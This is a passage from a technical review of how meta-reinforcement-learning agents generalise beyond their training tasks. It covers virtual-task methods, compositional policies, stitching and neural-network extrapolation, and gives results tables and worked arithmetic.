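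Exploration is the first obstacle. The best search route for the training tasks misses most of the 27 test squares, and training never requires the agent to search elsewhere. VariBAD failed on most of the test goals. RL²'s test return was high early in meta-training but fell as the policy overfitted the training tasks.

If the agent does find the goal by chance, its encoder has to represent a task unlike any in training, and may confuse it with a familiar one. Even a correct latent variable may be useless to a policy that has never received such a value. Something similar may have happened when Perez and colleagues tested HalfCheetah on steeper slopes. The inferred vectors were in the right order, but the agent gained little from them.

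MAML has no encoder that could misidentify the task. It still runs a standard reinforcement learning algorithm on the new task, so it could in theory adapt eventually, as Liu (2026) points out in *An Information-Theoretic Analysis of OOD Generalization in Meta-Reinforcement Learning*. But it needs informative experience, and often a lot of it. Lee and Chung gave two MAML-like methods 20 episodes per task, while RL² and VariBAD got four on the grid. The MAML-like methods did poorly on the grid, where the reward is the same everywhere except at the goal. They made more progress with simulated robots, where the reward at every step gives information about the task.

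### Virtual tasks

Lee and Chung's method, latent dynamics mixture, prepares the agent for unfamiliar tasks by having it practise on imagined ones, known as virtual tasks.

1. Several copies of the agent, usually 14, practise on training tasks, and an encoder infers a latent variable zᵢ for each copy's task.
2. The method draws random weights αᵢ and adds up the latent variables to get a new one, z = Σ αᵢzᵢ.
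3. A decoder, which has learned to predict rewards from a latent variable and a state, turns z into a new reward function.
4. Other copies, usually two, act in a real training environment but receive the imagined rewards. All the copies share one policy, so it learns from real and virtual tasks together.

For a mixture of M tasks, the weights are

αᵢ = βdᵢ − (β − 1)/M

where d₁, …, d_M are a sample from a Dirichlet distribution, which here means random non-negative numbers that add up to 1. The weights also add up to 1, whatever the value of β. If β is 1, no weight is negative and every mixture lies between the training tasks. If β is larger, some weights can be negative, and the mixture can lie outside them.

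Suppose the method mixes three tasks with target velocities of 1, 2 and 3, and β is 2. Each weight is then 2dᵢ − 1/3, which ranges from −1/3 to 5/3. If the latent variable is linear in velocity, the slowest virtual task has a velocity of 5/3 × 1 − 1/3 × 2 − 1/3 × 3 = 0, and the fastest has −1/3 × 1 − 1/3 × 2 + 5/3 × 3 = 4. Setting β to 2 doubles each mixture's distance from the average velocity of 2, so a quarter of the virtual tasks fall outside the training range of 1 to 3.

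This only works if the encoder arranges tasks sensibly and the decoder responds sensibly to new latent variables. At first, the grid decoder predicted no reward on squares that had never contained a goal in training, whatever the latent variable. Lee and Chung fixed this with dropout, which randomly blanked out 70% of the decoder's state input during training so that it had to rely on the latent variable.

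With virtual tasks, the agent reached 19 of the 27 test goals on average. The method also outperformed RL² and VariBAD on a HalfCheetah task, where the training velocities were below 0.5 or between 3 and 3.5 and the test velocities lay between those ranges, but its advantage there shrank as training continued. With too few copies on virtual tasks, the test return soon fell to the level of RL², while with too many, the policy had difficulty learning the real tasks.

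These tests used held-out values inside the training range. To test the method beyond it, Lee and Chung moved the outermost training goals inwards. Raising β then improved the returns on goals outside the training squares but lowered them on held-out goals between those squares. The best β therefore depends on the kind of test the agent will face, which a researcher may not know in advance. In most of Lee and Chung's experiments, β = 1 worked best.

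Virtual tasks could also supply new combinations of known values, but mixing doesn't do so automatically. In the earlier friction and gravity example, mixtures with β = 1 stay inside the triangle of training tasks, which excludes (0.5, 0.5). To produce that task from the triangle's corners, the method would have to add (0.5, 1) and (1, 0.5) and subtract (1, 1). Even if the latent variable is linear in both factors, giving (1, 1) a weight of −1 requires β to be at least 4.

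### More accurate virtual tasks

Kim, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Task-Aware Virtual Training*, use the same formula, with β = 2 and usually M = 3, but try to make the virtual tasks more realistic. Their encoder learns to place tasks at distances that match how much their rewards and transitions differ. For tasks i and j, the target distance is

d(i, j) = E[ |Rᵢ − Rⱼ| + ηW₂(Pᵢ, Pⱼ) ]

where the average is over recorded states and actions, W₂ measures how far apart the two distributions of next states are, and η sets how much that difference counts. A point halfway between two latent variables is then more likely to represent a task that is halfway between them.

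The decoder predicts next states as well as rewards, so virtual tasks can also vary properties such as the robot's mass. Two other training objectives help keep the imagined experience realistic. One trains the encoder to recover roughly the latent variable that generated the experience. The other trains a separate network to tell imagined experience from real experience, and trains the decoder to make this harder. Errors in the imagined next states still led the agent to overestimate its future rewards. Kim and colleagues therefore used a blend of 10% imagined and 90% real next state when the robot's mass varied.

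To explore a new task, the new agent switches every 20 or 50 steps between latent variables that represent virtual tasks, whereas PEARL acts on a random guess for a whole episode. In a test where an ant had to find a goal, this switching took the ant to more of the possible goal positions.

### Results on Meta-World

Kim and colleagues compared the methods on two Meta-World tasks, in which a robot arm either pushes an object to a goal or reaches for the goal. They divided the box of possible goal positions into 5 × 5 × 5 = 125 smaller boxes. The central 27 form the inner region and the other 98 form the outer region. In the original test, the agents train and are tested on goals from the whole box. In the "inner" test, they train on goals in the outer region and are tested on goals in the inner one. The "outer" test reverses this. Each set-up has 50 training goals. The table gives average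 success rates over five runs, including Amago's, which uses a transformer as its memory.

| Method | Push, original | Push, inner | Push, outer | Reach, original | Reach, inner | Reach, outer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RL² | 0.98 | 0.79 | 0.38 | 0.95 | 0.86 | 0.73 |
| MAML | 0.94 | 0.78 | 0.55 | 0.97 | 0.56 | 0.48 |
| PEARL | 0.61 | 0.79 | 0.55 | 0.48 | 0.52 | 0.48 |
| VariBAD | 0.88 | 0.83 | 0.65 | 0.73 | 0.82 | 0.82 |
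| Amago | 0.87 | 0.98 | 0.83 | 0.71 | 0.93 | 0.43 |
| Latent dynamics mixture | 0.83 | 0.77 | 0.72 | 0.76 | 0.87 | 0.79 |
| Task-Aware Virtual Training | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.92 | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.99 |

On Push, RL² and the new method both succeed 98% of the time in the original test, but on outer goals RL² succeeds only 38% of the time and the new method 92%. A high score on the original test therefore does not guarantee success beyond the training range. MAML can in theory keep learning, but this does not give it a consistent advantage. It does better than RL² on the outer Push goals and worse on the outer Reach goals.

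The agents in each column trained on a different region, so the difference between two columns is only a rough measure of lost performance. VariBAD scores higher on both held-out Reach tests than on the original, and PEARL does better on inner Push goals than on the original ones. Some regions may be easier to learn from, and some of the differences may be noise, since VariBAD's Reach scores have standard deviations of 0.11 to 0.12. The table also has no scores on the training goals of the held-out set-ups, so we can't tell whether RL² scored 0.38 only because it failed to extrapolate or also because it learned less from the inner region.

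The outer goals are also fairly close to the training range. The test uses the centre of each small box, so no coordinate is beyond the range by more than a sixth of its width. With M = 3 and β = 2, mixtures can go up to two-thirds of the width beyond either end. If the latent variable is linear in position, the virtual tasks cover every outer test goal. The new method may have succeeded by extending its training range, much as domain randomisation does, although it had no access to real tasks in the outer region.

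Of the 98 outer goals, 54 are beyond the training range in one coordinate, 36 in two and 8 in all three. Separate scores for these groups could have shown whether tasks get harder as more factors take new values, as Kirk and colleagues expect.

The inner test is harder to classify. Training on the outer region includes every value of each coordinate, so an inner goal is a new combination if the coordinates count as separate factors. But training goals surround the inner region, so an agent could succeed by interpolating between them. The test therefore doesn't isolate the ability to recombine separate factors, such as a disabled leg and a walking direction, and no other test in the paper does either.

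Most of the paper's other held-out tests, on simulated walking and running robots, also use values between those in training. For Hopper and another walking robot, body mass is multiplied by less than 0.5 or by 3 to 3.5 in training, and by 0.75 to 2.75 in testing. On the second robot, the new method came close to a version that had also trained on the test tasks. Latent dynamics mixture failed to adapt to new masses because it generates only new rewards.

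The exception is an ant that trained in only two directions, 0° and 90°, and was tested at 45°, 135° and 315°. The new method performed well and others did poorly, but the virtual tasks may again have included the test directions. This agent mixed two tasks at a time with β = 2. If its latent variable is linear in the angle, the mixtures run from −45° (the same direction as 315°) to 135°, and the ends of that interval are the two test directions beyond the training range.

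### Robust and adaptive methods

Other methods try to handle unfamiliar tasks without inventing any in advance. MIER, from 2020, relabels stored experience from earlier tasks to fit the new one, then trains the policy on it. Because the policy keeps learning, this could help when it cannot handle a new latent variable. In Kim and colleagues' tests, MIER's success rate was 0.59 on the original Push goals, 0.45 on the inner ones and 0.61 on the outer ones. Its success rate did not fall on the outer goals, but it was not very high on the original ones.

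DiAMetR, which Ajay and others introduced in 2022, trains several policies, each for a different degree of mismatch between training and test tasks, and chooses among them at test time. RoML, from 2023, samples the hardest training tasks more often to improve worst-case performance. But sampling some tasks more often doesn't add any tasks beyond the training range. If the training loads range from 2 to 6 kg, RoML might sample 6 kg most often, which would help at 7 kg only if the two loads need similar behaviour.

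### A theoretical limit on the loss

Liu proves an upper limit on how much return a meta-learning agent can lose between its training tasks and its test tasks. For rewards between 0 and 1, the expected loss is at most

[ √(2D) + √(2I₁/n) + √(2I₂/n) ] / (1 − γ)

where n is the number of training tasks. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the training and test distributions, a measure of how much they differ. I₁ measures how much the shared starting point of all the adapted policies depends on the particular training tasks. I₂ is a sum over the training tasks of how much information each adapted policy retains about its own task.

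Adding training tasks reduces the second term but does not remove the third, because I₂ is itself a sum over tasks. It has no effect on the first, so even unlimited training tasks cannot make the limit small if the test tasks are too different. Liu also splits D into differences in starting states, transitions and rewards, which could help a researcher find the source of the mismatch.

The limit becomes uninformative once D reaches 0.5, because the first term alone then equals 1/(1 − γ), the most any agent can lose when rewards are between 0 and 1. If friction follows a normal distribution in both training and test, shifting its average by one standard deviation can be enough to reach this point. D can also be infinite, for instance when training and test tasks give different fixed rewards for the same action. It could be infinite for every test with a new goal position, whether the goal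 is a new combination of familiar coordinates or lies beyond the training range, so the limit doesn't explain why one kind of test should be harder than the other.

A second result in the paper avoids infinite values, but it applies only when the test tasks are a subset of the training tasks. In that case, adding training tasks largely unrelated to the test tasks may not improve the guarantee and can weaken it.

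### Comparisons from 2026

*Temporal Consistency Improves Generalization in Contextual Offline Meta Reinforcement Learning* (Nakhaei, Scannell and colleagues, 2026) gives some of the clearest comparisons between values inside and beyond the training range. The agents learn from recorded data on 20 tasks. In a new task, they start with a latent variable of zero and update it at every step of the scored episode. The new method trains its encoder both to tell tasks apart and to help predict several steps ahead, while an older method, FOCAL, trains its encoder only to tell tasks apart. These are the two methods' average returns on familiar ranges and on held-out values.

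| Task | Held-out values | FOCAL, familiar | FOCAL, held out | New method, familiar | New method, held out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheetah speed | inside range | 447 | 608 | 706 | 756 |
| Finger speed | inside range | 747 | 771 | 943 | 948 |
| Walker speed | inside range | 653 | 660 | 786 | 773 |
| Cheetah length and speed | beyond range | 825 | 827 | 935 | 866 |
| Finger length and speed | beyond range | 863 | 787 | 972 | 887 |
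| Walker length and speed | beyond range | 899 | 658 | 937 | 788 |
| Hopper mass | beyond range | 535 | 547 | 566 | 583 |
| Walker friction | beyond range | 522 | 474 | 578 | 474 |

Both methods lost little or nothing on held-out speeds inside the training range. Beyond the range, the new method lost between 7% and 18% in four of the five tests and nothing on Hopper. It lost less than FOCAL when Walker's length and speed varied (16% against 27%). On the same test for Cheetah, FOCAL lost nothing and the new method lost 7%, though the new method still had the higher return. The held-out Cheetah speeds may have been easier, since training speeds went up to 10, while those in the speed test went no higher than 6.

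Completely new types of task were much harder. After training on the ten types in Meta-World's ML10, the new method succeeded 84% of the time on those types and 15% on five others. After training on the 45 types in ML45, it succeeded 59% of the time on those types and 24% on new ones. The best competing method succeeded 6% of the time on the new types in ML10 and 18% in ML45. Greater variety in training seems to have helped, but even with adaptation, the new method succeeded far less often on new types than on those it had trained on.

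Nakhaei and colleagues also found that, in most of their experiments, misjudging the task added more to the agents' prediction errors than compressing the state or predicting the next state did. They took these measurements during training, so the results don't show whether misjudging the task is also the largest source of error beyond the training range.

Grigsby, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Meta-Reinforcement Learning with Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning*, varied the environment and the reward separately. In their tasks, an agent moves around a 9 × 9 grid whose coloured cells can appear in any arrangement, and the reward depends on the cell it occupies. An agent based on RL² generalised better when trained on more arrangements or reward functions, but it needed many of both to do nearly as well on new tasks as on training tasks. Behaviour foundation models, which train without rewards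 to pursue many possible goals, adapted to new rewards when the arrangement stayed the same. They failed when training included several arrangements, because they could not infer which one they were in.

Grigsby and colleagues then gave such models an encoder that infers the environment from recent experience, and tested them on a simulated humanoid that copies recorded human movements. The table shows the average error in the humanoid's joint positions.

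| Training | Familiar conditions | Unfamiliar wind and gravity |
|---|---|---|
| No variation in wind or gravity | 117 | 195 |
| Varied wind and gravity | 133 | 152 |
| Varied wind and gravity, with encoder | 122 | 146 |

In unfamiliar conditions, varied training reduced the error by 43 points, and the encoder reduced it by only 6 more. The encoder helped more in familiar conditions, where it reduced the error by 11 points.

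## What lets an agent handle new combinations?

An agent can handle a new combination if its training tasks contain enough information to determine the right behaviour for it, and if its network combines the factors in the right way. Suppose a robot pushes boxes across a floor at constant speed. The table gives the force it needs, in newtons, for three tasks it has practised and leaves out the fourth.

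| | Calm air | Headwind |
|---|---|---|
| Light box | 3 | 5 |
| Heavy box | 6 | ? |

If the boxes have the same shape, the wind adds 2 newtons to each, so the missing force is 6 + 5 − 3 = 8. If the columns were instead a smooth floor and a rough floor, with the same three known forces, the missing force would be 6 × 5 ÷ 3 = 10, because friction is proportional to weight. If the heavy box also sank into the rough floor, the known forces would not determine the missing one. A network flexible enough to represent any interaction can match all three known forces and still predict the fourth incorrectly.

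The choice of training tasks matters too. If the factors' effects add, m + n − 1 numbers determine a table of m rows and n columns, so the agent needs at least that many training tasks. Those tasks must also link the values to each other. An agent that practised only with the light box in calm air and the heavy box in a headwind could not tell the effect of weight from the effect of wind, as on the diagonal of the friction and load grid.

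To handle new combinations, an agent must be trained on every value of each factor and on enough pairs to link those values. The factors' effects must also combine in a form that the network can represent and tends to learn.

### A policy built from two embeddings

Hu, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Synthesized Policies for Transfer and Adaptation across Tasks and Environments*, treated the environment and the task as two factors. Their agent has an embedding, a learned list of 128 numbers, for each environment and another for each task. It combines the two into a policy:

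π(a | s) ∝ exp( ψₛᵀ U φₐ + b ), where U = Σₖ αₖ(e_env, e_task) Θₖ

Here ψₛ and φₐ are lists of state and action features, and b is a constant. The rule is bilinear because, apart from the constant, the exponent is linear in the state features and in the action features. All environments and tasks share the matrices Θₖ. A small network turns the two embeddings into the weights αₖ, which set how much each matrix contributes. For a new pair, the agent looks up two embeddings it already knows, computes the weights and can act at once. The small network can combine the embeddings in many ways, so their effects need not add.

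Hu and colleagues also added two losses to keep the embeddings distinct. One classifier predicts the environment from the agent's states and actions by comparing them with every environment's embedding, and another does the same for tasks. The losses are −log P(environment | x) and −log P(task | x), summed over the steps of an episode, where x describes the state and action. Neither loss directly penalises an environment embedding for containing information about tasks. Environment and task information are separated mostly because the look-up gives each environment the same embedding whatever the task.

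The main test used GridWorld, a game with 20 mazes and 20 tasks. In each task, the agent has to collect two coloured treasures in a set order. It sees the 3 × 3 squares around it and the positions of all the treasures. The agents trained on 144 of the 400 pairs of maze and task, which included every maze and every task at least once, and were tested on the other 256. The second test used THOR, a realistic simulator in which the agent has to find an object in one of 19 kitchens and put it in the fridge, microwave or sink. The agents again trained on 144 pairs, this time of kitchen and task, and were tested on 199 new ones. They learned mainly by imitating demonstrations, not by reinforcement learning. The table gives success rates in per cent.

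| Agent | GridWorld, trained pairs | GridWorld, new pairs | THOR, trained pairs | THOR, new pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Composed policy | 83.3 | 82.1 | 55.6 | 35.4 |
| Single network given both embeddings | 69.0 | 66.1 | 47.5 | 25.8 |
| No environment embedding | 64.1 | 41.5 | 52.2 | 33.3 |
| Separate modules for environment and task | 50.9 | 30.4 | 51.5 | 14.4 |

A fifth agent, which used successor features, never succeeded in GridWorld. The composed policy lost almost nothing on new pairs of maze and task, but in THOR it lost 20 points and was only 2 points ahead of an agent that had no embedding for the kitchen.

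In the published reviews of *Synthesize Policies for Transfer and Adaptation across Tasks and Environments* (2018), one reviewer called the THOR results a bit weak. Another regretted the reliance on imitation, because reinforcement learning gives much noisier feedback and the method might not work with it at all. Hu and colleagues report that further training with PPO raised the composed policy's success on new GridWorld pairs to 96%. But that training started from the imitated policy, so it doesn't show that reinforcement learning alone would have produced a policy that handles new pairs as well.

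The abstract's claim that 40% of pairs are enough comes from a smaller GridWorld experiment with ten mazes and ten tasks. Hu and colleagues published the composed policy's success rate on each of the 100 pairs, and the averages below are calculated from those rates. The last column assumes that the agent succeeded 96% of the time on trained pairs, as it did when it was trained on ten pairs.

| Training pairs | Average over all 100 pairs | Approximate average over new pairs |
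|---|---|---|
| 10 | 19% | 10% |
| 20 | 45% | 32% |
| 30 | 71% | 61% |
| 40 | 89% | 84% |

With ten training pairs, each maze occurred with only one task, so no shared maze or task linked the pairs, and the agent nearly always failed on new ones. Nineteen well-chosen pairs would be enough to fit an additive rule, but with 20 the agent still failed about two-thirds of the time. Some mazes and tasks may have remained unlinked, or the network may have needed several examples of each to learn how the two factors combine.

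### A new maze, a new task, or both

Hu and colleagues then tried two harder settings. These are closer to strong generalisation because a new maze or task is an unseen value of an unordered factor. After training on ten mazes and ten tasks, the agent received ten new mazes and ten new tasks. It learned embeddings for them from a small number of demonstrations and kept the rest of its network fixed.

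In one setting, the agent saw one demonstration for each pairing of a new maze with a known task, and one for each pairing of a known maze with a new task, 200 in total. In the other setting, the maze and the task were both new, and the agent saw one demonstration for each of the 100 pairs. In both settings, the agent had ten demonstrations from which to learn each new embedding. These are the success rates in per cent.

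| Demonstrations | Agent | New maze, known task | Known maze, new task | Both new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One part new | Composed policy | 50.5 | 21.5 | 13.5 |
| One part new | Single network | 13.8 | 20.7 | 6.3 |
| Both parts new | Composed policy | 42.7 | 19.4 | 12.9 |
| Both parts new | Single network | 14.6 | 18.3 | 7.2 |

The paper's table and text are inconsistent about the two middle columns. In the table, scores are higher for new mazes, as shown here, but according to the text, new tasks were easier. Either way, the composed policy had a large advantage in one of these conditions and almost none in the other, and it rarely succeeded when both the maze and the task were new.

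In the last composed-policy row, the agent did best on a kind of pair it had never seen demonstrated, even though it had seen a demonstration of every pair in the "both new" column and of none in the other two. A rough embedding can evidently be useful when paired with a well-learned one, but two rough embeddings together usually fail.

### Separate modules for a robot arm

A modular network goes further than separate embeddings by giving each factor value its own part of the policy. *Modular Lifelong Reinforcement Learning via Neural Composition* (Mendez, van Seijen and Eaton, 2022) developed such networks so that agents could reuse old components in later tasks. *CompoSuite* (Mendez, Hussing and colleagues, 2022) tested a variant on its 256 robot-arm tasks. The variant has one module for each arm, object, obstacle and objective. Each task uses four modules, one of each kind, in a chain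 from obstacle to object to objective to arm. Each module passes its output to the next, and the arm's module produces the action.

The baseline was a single network with the same total number of parameters. Both agents trained with PPO and received a label listing the task's four elements. The table gives their success rates on combinations they had not practised.

| Training tasks | Single network | Modular network |
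|---|---|---|
| 224 of all 256 | 0.41 | 0.88 |
| 56 of all 256 | 0.18 | 0.08 |
| 32 of the 64 with the IIWA arm | 0.49 | 0.12 |
| 56, only one of them pick-and-place | 0.09 | 0.01 |

The modular network was far better with 224 training tasks and worse in every other test. This is probably because each module learns only from the tasks that contain its element, which on average is 56 tasks when there are 224 in total, but only 14 when there are 56. The network needs more tasks than an additive rule would, because a robot's movements are not a sum of four numbers and each module has to learn to work with whatever the others pass to it. An additive rule for four factors with four values each has only 13 free numbers, so 56 tasks would be plenty to fit it.

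In the last row, both agents had to perform pick-and-place in new combinations after practising it in just one. The single network's few successes were almost all with the arm from that one training task. Its success rate was 0.30 with that arm and 0.03 with the others, so little of what it learned about pick-and-place transferred to other arms.

In *Robotic Manipulation Datasets for Offline Compositional Reinforcement Learning*, Hussing, Mendez-Mendez and colleagues (2024) repeated the comparison with recorded data, so the agents did not have to explore. When the agents imitated an expert on 224 tasks, the modular network succeeded on 88% of new combinations and the single network on 73%. The expert also had a modular network, which may have made its behaviour easier for another modular network to copy. With data from an agent that succeeded only 30% of the time, the two networks performed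 about equally, at 22% and 21%.

Even with expert data, agents still struggled with elements they had rarely seen in training. Hussing and colleagues included one arm, object, obstacle or objective in only one of 56 training tasks. On new tasks with that element, the modular imitator succeeded 10% to 25% of the time and the single network 2% to 8%, although the modular imitator succeeded on at least 97% of its training tasks.

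*Iterative Compositional Data Generation for Robot Control*, from late 2025, trains a generative model on recorded CompoSuite tasks and uses it to produce artificial data for combinations that have no recorded data. A policy then trains on the artificial data, so the policy itself does not have to generalise. For example, the generative model can learn from the Panda arm with a box, the Jaco arm with a box and the Panda arm with a plate, and then generate data for the Jaco arm with a plate, which corresponds to the missing cell in the box-pushing table.

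The model encodes each factor separately but learns how the factors affect each other instead of following a fixed chain. It produced better policies for new combinations than a model with hard-coded modules, and after several rounds its policies solved nearly all the held-out tasks. After each round, the researchers ran the new policies in the held-out tasks and kept the artificial data that had led to success, so the later rounds used some feedback from the test tasks and were not purely zero-shot.

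### Joining pieces of experience

Recombination can also happen within a single environment. In *Closing the Gap between TD Learning and Supervised Learning*, Ghugare, Geist and colleagues (2024) treat an agent's starting state and its goal as two factors. Suppose the recorded data include trips from A to B and from B to C, but none from A to C. An agent that can travel from A to C has joined two pieces of experience, which researchers call stitching. It has also handled a new combination of factors, because the data included A as a start and C as a goal only in separate trips.

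Some algorithms have no built-in way to handle new combinations. One family learns by imitation. It takes an action from a recorded trip, picks a state that the trip reached later, and trains the policy to take that action when that state is the goal. If no single trip goes from A to C, the policy never trains on that pair of start and goal, even with unlimited data.

Temporal difference learning instead adjusts its estimate of how good an action is by

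Q(s, a) ← r + γQ(s′, a′)

where s′ and a′ are the next state and action. The estimate for each step depends on the estimate for the next, so the value of reaching C can spread back from B to A although no trip covered the whole route.

Ghugare and colleagues tested two imitation methods, Decision Transformer and RvS, in mazes. They found that the usual benchmark did not test stitching, which means joining parts of separate recorded trips into a new route, because most of its test pairs of start and goal already occurred together in the training data. They therefore recorded new data in which each trip stayed within one region of the maze, and tested the agents on trips between regions. Both methods performed poorly. Ten times as much data barely helped Decision Transformer, and adding layers to its network made no difference.

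Adding training examples that link separate trips worked better. When one recorded trip came close to another, Ghugare and colleagues took a later state from the second trip and used it as a goal for the first. This improved both methods on five of six maze tasks. It requires a measure of how close states are, which can be hard to find, although a simple distance between images helped in most of the image-based tests.

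Bortkiewicz, Pałucki and colleagues (2025), in *Is Temporal Difference Learning the Gold Standard for Stitching in RL?*, dispute that stitching depends on the type of algorithm. In most realistic environments, two trips never pass through the same state, so even temporal difference learning has to generalise between similar states. They compared temporal difference learning with Monte Carlo methods, which learn from the total return of whole episodes rather than passing estimates from one step to the next. The agents had to carry boxes to target squares on a grid.

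The Monte Carlo agents could stitch too. Temporal difference learning was slightly better, but enlarging the network that estimates values mattered much more than the choice of method. This doesn't directly contradict the finding about Decision Transformer, because its extra layers were in a network that imitates actions. The box-carrying agents also gathered their own experience, so exploration may have supplied links that a fixed set of recordings lacks.

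Stitching became unreliable with several boxes. In one test, agents trained to move boxes between neighbouring quarters of the grid had to move them to the diagonally opposite quarter. They could do this in two familiar stages, but an agent that carried one box ahead of the others created an arrangement it had never seen in training, although the start and goal were familiar. Success dropped quickly as the number of boxes grew, even with temporal difference learning.

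In another test, the agents trained with some boxes already in place and then had to move all of them. Bortkiewicz and colleagues count this as stitching because the start and the goal are each familiar. But if we treat the number of boxes to move as a factor, the test goes beyond the training range. Some Monte Carlo agents had only a small generalisation gap on this test, often close to that of temporal difference learning.

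### Do separate representations cause the gain?

Separate representations probably help agents handle new combinations, but most of these experiments can't show how much, because the agents that had them also learned the training tasks better. In GridWorld, the composed policy led the single network by 14 points on trained pairs and by 16 on new ones, so only about 2 points of its lead are specific to recombination. In CompoSuite, with 224 training tasks, the modular network was about twice as successful in training as agents that learned each task alone, while the single network was barely better than those agents. Much of the modular network's lead on new combinations was therefore already present in training.

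In the GridWorld comparison, the single network also received separate embeddings but lacked the bilinear rule, so this comparison doesn't test separation either. The agent without an environment embedding is more informative. When Hu and colleagues limited every agent's view to its own square and the positions of the treasures, that agent succeeded on only 6% of new pairs, compared with 52% for the single network and 77% for the composed policy. The embedding must have held information about the maze's layout that remained useful in new tasks. This is good evidence that an agent has to represent both factors, but not that it has to represent them separately.

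Hu and colleagues also removed their extra losses one at a time. The agent did much worse on both trained and new pairs without the loss that identifies the task. Removing the loss that identifies the environment slowed learning, but the agent still reached a high success rate. The losses therefore seem to help the agent learn the tasks, with no clear extra benefit for new combinations.

Strictly separate modules can do worse than a single network. The GridWorld agent with separate modules averaged 30% on new pairs, with a standard deviation of 20 points over three runs, and its best results only matched the single network's. A reviewer wondered whether Hu and colleagues had tuned the baselines carefully, so the average may understate how well modular networks can do. But CompoSuite's modular network also did worse than a single network when trained on few tasks.

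The best evidence for a causal role comes from the work on artificial robot data, in which models with a separate encoder for each factor did better on new combinations than models with one shared encoder. Hard-coded modules did worse, so it seems to help to encode the factors separately but let the network learn how they interact.

Separate parts may still need to be trained together. Kim and colleagues' network could combine vectors from different sine curves only after training that included such mixtures, and *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) similarly found that training on separate skills was not enough to teach language models to combine them. This could also explain why the GridWorld agent needed far more than the minimum number of pairs. Each additional pair links more values and also gives the network another example of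 how a maze and a task combine.

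## What would let an agent extrapolate, and when must it fail?

An agent can extrapolate only if its design includes a correct assumption about how the task continues outside the training range. Training data cannot replace this assumption, because many different rules fit the same data but give different predictions outside its range. Standard neural networks have a crude default assumption, roughly that trends continue in a straight line. Researchers have built in better assumptions for particular kinds of task, and these work well for a limited distance beyond the training range.

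### Why more data inside the range does not help

Suppose a robot pushes boxes of 2 to 6 kg and finds that each kilogram takes 3 newtons of force. The rule "force = 3 × mass" fits every box. So does a rule that gives the same forces up to 6 kg but requires 5 newtons for each additional kilogram, which could be true if heavier boxes sink into the floor. The two rules give 30 and 38 newtons for a 10 kg box, and a million more boxes between 2 and 6 kg would fit both equally well. In general, if a function f fits the training data, so does f + g for any function g that is zero inside the training range, no matter what values g takes outside it.

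A weak assumption narrows the possibilities near the edge of the training range. If the force never changes by more than 5 newtons per kilogram, a 6.1 kg box needs within half a newton of the 18 newtons that a 6 kg box needs. For a 10 kg box, the same assumption allows anything up to 38 newtons. Assuming that force is proportional to mass gives an exact answer for any box, but this stronger assumption is more likely to be wrong.

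An agent also needs an assumption to handle new combinations, such as the additive rule in the earlier box-pushing table, but a researcher can often test that assumption on combinations held out of training. The researcher could run a similar check for values beyond the training range by training on boxes of 2 to 5 kg and testing at 6 kg. Success would support the assumption but wouldn't prove that it holds at 7 kg.

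Widening the training range avoids this problem rather than solving it, and virtual tasks rely on an assumption of their own, about the decoder.

### How standard networks continue

Many neural networks consist of ReLU units, which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. Such a network computes a function made of straight pieces, so its predictions must eventually follow a straight line. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *How Neural Networks Extrapolate*, showed that this tends to happen very close to the training data. For a network with two layers, they proved that in any direction v from the origin,

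f((t + h)v) − f(tv) → βh as t → ∞

where β is a constant slope for that direction. The difference from a straight line shrinks in proportion to 1/t.

The proof assumes an infinitely wide network that learns in infinitely small steps, but ordinary networks of various depths and widths behaved the same way in experiments. When Xu and colleagues fitted straight lines to the networks' predictions outside the training range, the lines explained more than 99% of the variation.

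Suppose a network fits y = x² perfectly between 0 and 1, then continues in a straight line with slope 2, the slope of the curve at x = 1. It predicts 3 at x = 2 and 5 at x = 3, but the true values are 4 and 9. In the experiments, ReLU networks extrapolated linear functions well but failed on quadratic, cosine and square-root ones. In robotics, continuing in a straight line could therefore be right for one factor and wrong for another. If a fixed force brakes a block on a frictionless track, the stopping distance is proportional to the block's mass and to the square of its speed, so a straight line could be correct for heavier blocks but badly wrong for faster ones.

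The network can fail to extrapolate even a linear function. Xu and colleagues proved that it extrapolates correctly if the training data cover every direction from the origin, for example by filling a box around the origin. Errors were much larger when some inputs were always positive in training or when one never changed. Masses and friction coefficients are always positive, so their raw values do not cover every direction. Subtracting the average from each factor would put the origin inside the training range, but would not help with a factor that never varied, the case that Ord calls hyperpolation.

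*Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably* (2023) describes a different default, in which a network's predictions often approach a constant as inputs move away from the training data. This constant is close to the best single prediction that ignores the input. If the training inputs for y = x² were spread evenly from 0 to 1, it would be the average value, 1/3. At x = 3 the true value is 9, so 1/3 is even further off than the straight line's 5. A policy with this tendency would drift towards the same action for all inputs far from its training data. That might be harmless if the action is cautious, but not if a heavier load needs more force than any in training.

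How a network extrapolates depends partly on the type of units it uses. Xu and colleagues found that a two-layer network of units that square their input extrapolated a quadratic function well, but a four-layer version did not, because the extra layers produce higher powers of the input. Choosing the right units therefore requires knowing the function's rough shape.

### A familiar value plus a familiar difference

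*Learning to Extrapolate* (Netanyahu, Gupta et al., 2023) turns extrapolation into a problem of new combinations. Its method is transductive, meaning it makes each prediction by comparing the new case with a training example. Suppose training covers the values 0 to 10 and the test value is 12. The method writes 12 as 8 + 4, where 8 is a training value, called the anchor, and 4 is the difference between other training values, such as 3 and 7. The network was trained on the anchor 8 and on the difference 4, but never on the two together, because their sum is outside the training range.

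The same problem then looks like the box-pushing table.

| | Difference of 1 | Difference of 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Anchor 2 | value at 3 | value at 6 |
| Anchor 8 | value at 9 | value at 12 (unknown) |

The missing value is at x = 12, which is beyond the training range. If the true function is y = 3x, the effects of anchor and difference add, which gives the correct answer, 18 + 27 − 9 = 36. If it is y = 2ˣ, they multiply, which also gives the correct answer, 64 × 512 ÷ 8 = 4,096.

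The network does not need to know in advance which rule applies, but it can only learn rules of the form

h(x) = f₁(Δ)g₁(a) + f₂(Δ)g₂(a) + … + fₚ(Δ)gₚ(a)

where a is the anchor, Δ is the difference x − a, and p is fairly small. This is the low-rank condition. The function 2ˣ needs one product, because 2^(a+Δ) = 2^a × 2^Δ, and 3x needs two. The function x² needs three, because (a + Δ)² = a² + 2aΔ + Δ². Training must also include enough pairs of anchors and differences to determine the missing ones, just as the table needs its other three cells.

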